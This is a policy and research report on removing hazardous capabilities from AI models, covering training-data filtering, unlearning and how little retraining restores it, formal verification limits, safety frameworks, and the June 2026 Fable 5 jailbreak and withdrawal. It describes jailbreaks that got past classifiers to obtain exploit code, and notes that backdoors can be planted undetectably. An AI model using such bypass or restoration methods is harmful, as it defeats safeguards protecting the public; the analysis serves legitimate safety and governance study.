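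A larger experiment had a much stronger effect. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter searched each document for words on a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strict version discarded every document containing two or more of these words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

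O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on harmless questions related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

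Discarding whole documents is imprecise, because dangerous passages can appear in otherwise harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short quotations. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

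Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier developers. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. The trend may not hold at that size, especially if larger models can work out what the filter removed.

Frontier developers publish little that would show whether removed knowledge stays removed. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, but Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI's own retraining study found that gpt-oss could still outscore human experts on some biology questions after further training with web access. Outsiders can't tell how much the filter helped because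 they have no unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

### Unlearned knowledge often comes back

Unlearning can make a model look ignorant while leaving most of the knowledge in place. In November 2026, two researchers at the AI company Reflection published a broad test of existing methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, required a successful method to meet two conditions:

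loss of useful skills ≤ ε

highest score on the unwanted skill, over all attacks within budget B and all question formats ≤ τ

Here ε is the most damage to other skills that the developer will accept, and τ is the highest tolerable score on the unwanted skill. An attack is an attempt to restore that skill, and B limits the attacker's resources, since someone with unlimited computing power could train a new model.

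No method met both conditions. In one experiment, Proud and Fram used models that refused all 159 of their geography questions. When the researchers instead gave the models a list of options, the models chose the right answer 91% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96% for the original model. This result is weakened because another AI model had ranked the options before the test, and across all the questions, the models that had refused to answer did no better than that ranking. But other experiments, with different facts and methods, also found models that could recognise an answer they no longer gave.

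Proud and Fram also tried to remove a model's ability to write programs in Perl while keeping its ability in two other programming languages, Python and Bash. They aimed to remove only about half of the model's success at Perl, and gentle changes to a small part of the model achieved this in all five runs. After training on just eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. Broader changes were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In a separate set, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they had removed enough Perl. When the researchers added Bash to the material the model should keep, all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

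Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived. SB 1047's clause on expert modification left open whether experts who retrain a model reveal an ability it already had or teach it a new one. The amount of retraining needed helps answer this. The model probably still had an ability that returns after very little training, but if it must first study a large amount of material on the subject, the experts have done much of the teaching themselves.

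*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that earlier researchers saw unlearned knowledge return even after further training on seemingly harmless, unrelated material. A customer who adapts a model for ordinary office work could therefore accidentally undo the removal. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to methods that suppress knowledge instead of erasing it, and reports a new method that withstands retraining better. Better methods may appear, but Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone cannot support a safety case for an open-weight model today.

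They also found a measurement problem that matters to any regulator who accepts unlearning as evidence. Developers usually train a model with more precise numbers than they store in the released file, and rounding can cancel small changes. In two sets of runs, the version in training showed 2.3 to 7.2 times as much forgetting as the released format, measured by how likely the model was to produce correct Perl. Part of the gap may come from running the model at lower precision, but a developer still needs to test the exact file it will release.

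### Filtering lasts longer, but not for ever

Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never acquired is harder than recovering knowledge that was suppressed after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as unfiltered models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly defeated those protections but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

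Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Restoring a model to the level of an unfiltered one took about 1.5 times as much medical text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after their strictest token filtering. The two studies used different models, subjects and unlearning methods, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Larger models also needed less further training to catch up, as a share of their original training, so filtering may not become more durable with scale even though its initial effect grows.

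*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, late 2026) combines filtering with suppression. It removes medical text from the training data and, during training, repeatedly pushes the model to become worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These results measure how hard it is to restore a capability, but they don't show that restoring it is impossible. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The harmless documents and questions used in their experiment reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. These difficulties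 could stop an amateur but probably wouldn't stop a government.

A rule that holds developers responsible for post-training modifications can require far more durability than anyone has demonstrated. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 held developers responsible for fine-tuning that used up to 25% of the original training compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, the further training used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and so roughly 0.06% of the compute. The developer of such a model would have had to extrapolate to about 450 times as much compute to claim that the capability would stay absent up to the bill's limit.

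### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of general skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove some of the ability to find and exploit software flaws from Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new frontier-scale open-weight model. It had noticed that this ability was improving as training progressed. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

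Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

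Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which shows that the cuts achieved little. But the experiment doesn't show that filtering from the start of training would fail. K3.1 Pro appears to build on K3, which could already do some hacking, and Moonshot made its cuts only in later stages of training. The cuts may also have missed some security material. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that general programming skill supplied most of what the model needed.

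The third explanation is plausible because attackers and programmers do much of the same work. To fix a serious bug, a programmer has to find it, work out which input triggers it and run the program to check. An attacker does the same, then exploits the bug instead of fixing it. A model that has practised debugging thousands of programs may therefore need little specialised material to learn the remaining steps. The Decoder reports a hypothesis that K3 was weak at hacking because its training data lacked such material. If so, the lack of it did not hold K3's successor back for long.

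Biology may be different in some respects, because nobody can deduce from general principles exactly which mutations appeared in a particular virus during an experiment. A model has to read the result somewhere or help someone repeat the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts of this kind, which come from a small part of the training data, and poorly for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. But making a weapon also takes planning and troubleshooting, and a model can learn those from harmless laboratory work. As models get better at reasoning, they may also fill in more of the gaps a filter leaves.

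By December the released Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, was performing about as well as a leading restricted model in a British government test. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. With so few attempts, the difference means little. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot's cuts would have fallen far short of meeting a rule that required the absence of strong hacking ability.

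### What a user can put back

Filtering controls what a model learns, but a user can still supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions with a summary of the research paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous biology, made the summaries much less useful. But no combination of defences withstood both the summaries and further training.

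A search tool can supply information in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find the material, the user could find it without the model, so the model may add little, though this is less true of a long project than of a single fact. Tools that people attach later can also supply the missing knowledge. For example, someone could connect a model with no knowledge of a certain pathogen to a specialised biology program that has that knowledge.

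When developers base an inability claim on filtering, they therefore need to specify what the model lacks. They can test fairly well whether it can recall particular facts unaided. The claim that it cannot help with a particular weapon is broader, because the model could also draw on documents, search engines and other programs, which filtering does not change.

### The cost to medicine and security

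Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so a filter strict enough to remove the dangerous knowledge will usually remove some useful knowledge too. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, though they measured no significant loss at their chosen cut-off. Rathi and Radford's token filter targeted medicine but also slightly weakened performance in biology. The strict biology filter that *Beyond Data Filtering* used for comparison also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A vaccine researcher may need the same facts about a virus that a weapons filter is designed to remove, and a general biology test may not show that they are missing.

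The overlap is even greater in security. Moonshot argued that open access to its model helps defenders, for example by letting them check old code that rarely gets a security review. A model that can't find flaws can't help with that. Well-funded attackers may be able to restore the missing skill or use another model, but a small hospital's IT staff probably can't. A rule requiring removal could therefore hurt defenders more than the most capable attackers, though it would still hinder amateurs.

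O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could reduce this drawback by training the model without the sensitive knowledge, then connecting it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. A filtered model can still use information it is given, which is usually a weakness of filtering, but here it would let a verified virologist get help that an anonymous customer can't. The company would have to decide whom to trust, and independent researchers or scientists in poorer countries might find it harder to qualify.

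### Why an open-weight release cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a private computer. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make them install the new one. Users can also remove any safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) makes both points and also notes the benefits of open weights, including private use, adaptation to specific tasks and safety research.

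A company that hosts its model can respond to new evidence. Martin reports that in December 2026 Anthropic announced it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Moonshot could not impose a similar restriction on people who had already downloaded K3.1 Pro. Hosting also makes unlearning more useful, because customers can retrain the model only in ways the company allows. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people use a model through channels its developer monitors. Hosting no longer provides this protection if somebody steals the weights.

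The same evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore be enough for a hosted release but too weak for an open-weight one. If the company is wrong, people can misuse a hosted model until the company notices and acts, but they can misuse an open-weight model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives outsiders time to find mistakes while the developer can still correct them. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for less than two weeks before publishing the weights in early November. AISI published its test results on 8 December, when it was too late to withdraw the model.

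## What mathematical proof could and could not guarantee

A model that passes many tests may still fail on a request nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every case, and some researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before anyone uses them. Engineers already prove properties of some ordinary software. Doing the same for a frontier model is much harder, partly because of its size and partly because nobody has stated precisely what the proof should show.

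### How formal verification works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement. Engineers first write the requirement in exact terms, as a specification. They then build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and prove that anything that behaves as the model describes will meet the specification. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks each step of the proof.

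Suppose a car must never exceed 100 km/h. Its controller reads the speed v at regular steps and cuts the engine's power whenever v is above 98. In the engineers' model, the engine can add at most 2 km/h per step, and the car never speeds up with the power off. If the car is within the limit at one step, there are two cases:

- v ≤ 98: the next speed is at most 98 + 2 = 100
- 98 < v ≤ 100: the power is off, so the next speed is at most v

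Either way, the car is still within the limit at the next step, and so at every later one. The proof covers journeys of any length and shows that the chance of speeding is exactly zero, which no number of clean tests could show. But the model assumes a flat road, so the proof doesn't apply on a steep hill, where the car can speed up with the power off. It also doesn't apply to a car whose speedometer reads 3 km/h too low.

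Proofs about software have similar gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The author found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program runs on.

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 test programs built on these libraries will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 MB, if the computer behaves as the proofs assume. They don't show that the libraries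 are free of other bugs.

### Two proposals for AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker that can handle nearly all of modern mathematics is 300 lines long, so people could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

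They apply this to a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about today's language models, whose inner workings they call "far too messy". They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code that a computer can verify. But they concede that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control. They propose instead that a second AI extract the knowledge by studying the first one's network. A law that required such proof today would therefore keep current frontier models off the market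 until someone found a way to replace them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows the AI to remain a black box if somebody can verify what it produces. The approach has three components, each graded on a scale of increasing assurance.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how the AI's actions affect the world | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
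| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier: whether the AI meets the specification | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Most of the capability evaluations that developers run today would rank at level 4 or below. But even level 9 requires only a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and would require developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to show that they meet that standard.

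A proof that the probability of failure is zero also holds only within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in reality be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. The system may be much safer than that, but the proof can't show it.

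### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

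ARIA's programme has since become less ambitious about governance. In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, because frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA expected. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. Even the original plan dealt with particular applications and did not try to prove that there were things a general-purpose chatbot could never help with.

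### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that computer science has already shown such proofs to be impossible, usually citing Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that for any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide whether each possible program has it.

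No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever print instructions for a weapon. The proof is easily adapted from the standard one in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program, M, and write a new one that runs M silently and prints the instructions once M finishes. Checking the new program would show whether M ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

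*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to a verifier that must work on any AI model, which is much harder than verifying one particular system. Rice's theorem does not prevent engineers from proving that the speed controller works, or Claude from proving that a library won't crash.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what a gatekeeper can confirm when it must approve programs before they run. If the rule is "never do X", it can confirm every violation by running the program until X happens, but it cannot confirm compliance for every safe program. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do X if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when he wrote. A longer rulebook doesn't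 solve the problem, because any reliable rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits.

A gatekeeper that approves only programs that come with a proof can still be useful, even though it will reject some safe ones. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of these proposals, Omohundro similarly argues that engineers should design systems so that they can verify them. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This is only partly reassuring, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant behaviour in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect.

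A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of prompts and answers isn't subject to Rice's theorem. It always finishes, and it has a finite number of possible prompts and answers, so a computer could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs raises something close to the general problem again, because its behaviour includes whatever those programs do.

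But the number of inputs alone doesn't make a proof impossible. Claude's proofs covered every possible file under 64 MB, and the number of such files has more than 150 million digits. This was possible because people write software in small parts with definite purposes, and a proof can deal with one part at a time. Nobody knows how to divide a frontier model's billions or trillions of parameters in this way. A short proof that a given model will never produce certain answers may exist, but researchers have no general method for finding one.

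Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. That is reasonable for an exact model of the computer, but a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find. An AI system may therefore be perfectly safe even if its developer has not found a proof.

### Nobody can yet specify "cannot help build a weapon"

A proof that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon would need a specification of which answers would help. Whether a paragraph about growing bacteria is dangerous depends on the organism and on the reader's skill, equipment and existing knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. They also point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts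 about human cells that scientists have to learn from data.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list everything a person might do and prove the system safe in every case. This could work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian's speed is limited. For weapons, the list would have to include what skilled, determined people could do with many ordinary scientific answers, so almost any model useful in biology would fail.

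A developer could instead prove something easier to specify, for example that a filter never lets through any of 1,000 listed passages about weapons. But the model could give the same information in different words, and the proof would still be correct.

A proof about one set of weights also does not apply to those weights after someone trains them further. No proof could cover unlimited retraining, since that could probably teach the model the missing skill.

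*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond the modelling that engineers use for buildings and bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges in support of their approach. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for studying AI more rigorously but weaker evidence for proving general safety, because bridge engineers have a narrow goal and know most of the forces involved. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least opens them to criticism.

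### Access and containment are easier to specify

Engineers can state some useful requirements exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings that protect a model's weights from the most advanced state attackers, using formally verified protocols and one-way data links.

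There is some evidence that such proofs hold up in practice. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter with people on board.

These guarantees have gaps too. A thief with a stolen password will pass a credential check, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. A DNA machine that checks orders against a list won't stop a pathogen that biologists haven't listed. Still, a machine that cannot make listed sequences is a realistic engineering goal. Tegmark and Omohundro's design software, by contrast, would have to prove each new molecule safe for humans, which would require much more biology than anyone knows.

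These proofs concern safeguards, so they could help a company show that outsiders cannot steal its model, but not that the model lacks a hazardous capability. They also do little to make an open-weight model safe. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to address this by making all sufficiently powerful hardware check for proofs, which would require a worldwide standard and new chips.

### What AI's new skill at proofs changes

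In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet verify software well enough for their plan. That has changed quickly. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, whose proofs others could check independently. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for Anthropic's project. Proofs that were too expensive for all but the most critical software are becoming affordable, which makes it much more reasonable for a regulator to require verified access controls.

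A safety claim about weapons has to start with a model of people and laboratories, whereas a mathematical conjecture is already an exact statement that can be proved without one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Ammann likewise expects people to spend their effort on checking specifications and assumptions.

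Researchers are trying to apply formal methods to language models. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a June 2026 PLDI keynote, describes ways to certify properties such as the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. Such guarantees would be valuable, but they could still fall well short of covering every conversation. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced a proof inspired by Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics, and presented it as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release.

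AI may also make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose and criticise them, and find cases where two drafts differ. A biologist could then look at a laboratory procedure that one draft permits and the other forbids, but an official would still have to decide which draft the law should follow.

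## When a capability cannot be ruled out: relying on safeguards

A developer that can't show that a hazardous capability is absent still has to decide whether to release its model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted a default of treating a model as having the capability, and adding safeguards, when tests can't rule it out. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the capability is absent, but the safety of the release depends on how well the safeguards work. A regulator who wants zero risk may respond by asking for safeguards that nobody can get past. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two new models.

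### Treating an open question as a yes

Most safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish on severe risks, pair capability thresholds with safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the threshold that Anthropic used in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model better against misuse and theft.

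If tests show that a model is clearly above or below the threshold, the framework specifies what to do. If the results are unclear, the company could wait for better tests, which might take months and settle nothing, or release the model as if it were harmless. Adding the safeguards that a dangerous model would need is usually faster than waiting and safer than assuming the model is harmless. Similarly, the February 2024 draft of SB 1047 allowed a developer that could not exclude a hazardous capability to release its model with safeguards.

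Anthropic applied the default to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. In one trial, participants who had the model's help in drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold as clearly as it had for earlier models, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. It therefore added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with such weapons. To make the weights harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them and required a second person to approve sensitive access. Anthropic could still rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, substantial help to state weapons programmes.

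In July 2025 OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having reached High, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second checked whether the answers in those conversations gave dangerous help. OpenAI could also suspend the accounts of people who seemed to be seeking such help.

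The companies had protection in place from the first day in case the two models had the capability. If the models lacked it, the companies had spent resources on protection they didn't need, and some biologists lost useful answers.

The default works only while the developer has stronger safeguards to add. It does little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried to show that gpt-oss lacked the dangerous capabilities instead of assuming that it had them. The same problem can arise with a hosted model. As models improve, developers have to ask whether the models have reached the next threshold, and at some point a developer may have no stronger safeguards ready. It then has to wait or break its own policy. *Common Elements* found that eight of the twelve companies with frameworks had stated when they would halt a model's development.

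### How firmly the frameworks bind a company

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and under its 2025 policy Anthropic aimed to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". An outsider cannot tell from either phrase how often a safeguard may fail.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often softened their most important promises, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most scored near zero on plans to look for dangers nobody has yet identified, and seven scored zero on involving internal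 auditors.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since the other industries have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. But they found that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore make much firmer commitments without inventing anything new.

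Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and, as TIME reported, dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. The version of OpenAI's framework quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does require safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, the level above High, whether or not the company plans to release it.

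### Fable 5: a dangerous model behind filters

By 2026 Anthropic knew that its best models could help hackers. In April it had limited its first "Mythos-class" model to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that models of this class "present significant risks" but argued that its safeguards were now robust enough for a general release. It did not argue that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, so its case for the release relied on the safeguards.

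The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. They have a difficult job because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic divides the requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing a working attack on a software flaw, are everyday tasks for security professionals but very dangerous in the wrong hands.
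- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block everything in the first two groups. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin, so a request that gets through because of a slight misjudgment will probably be harmless.

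Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses this margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would normally block but that is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. The difference matters because a serious cyberattack has many steps, including finding a flaw, exploiting it, spreading through the network and avoiding detection. With a narrow jailbreak, attackers may get help with one step and need a new bypass for the next, whereas a universal jailbreak could help with all of them.

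Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected people to find narrow ones soon and probably a universal one eventually. It planned to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop, and to detect and stop the attacks that succeeded. To help do this, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some of them disliked.

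### The withdrawal on 12 June

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. At their suggestion, he raised it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

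On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Herrera and Nolan write that the officials wanted the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the officials asked the company to take the models down and gave no details of the threat. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

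Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives two arguments against the order. The first is that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The second is that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that if governments recalled models whenever somebody found a narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

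### What the government gave as its reasons

Freifeld and Shepardson write in the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. His letter did not rest on a general standard for safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks his fear had a factual basis, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities. But it calls it unprecedented for a licence requirement to cover every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

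Officials also blamed Anthropic's reaction. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding and says its unwillingness to address the government's concerns damaged trust. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything.

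The jailbreak may have been the trigger but not the whole cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials worried about who was getting access to the earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration earlier in the year over military uses of its models.

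The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Administration officials believed it unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to FOX Business. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

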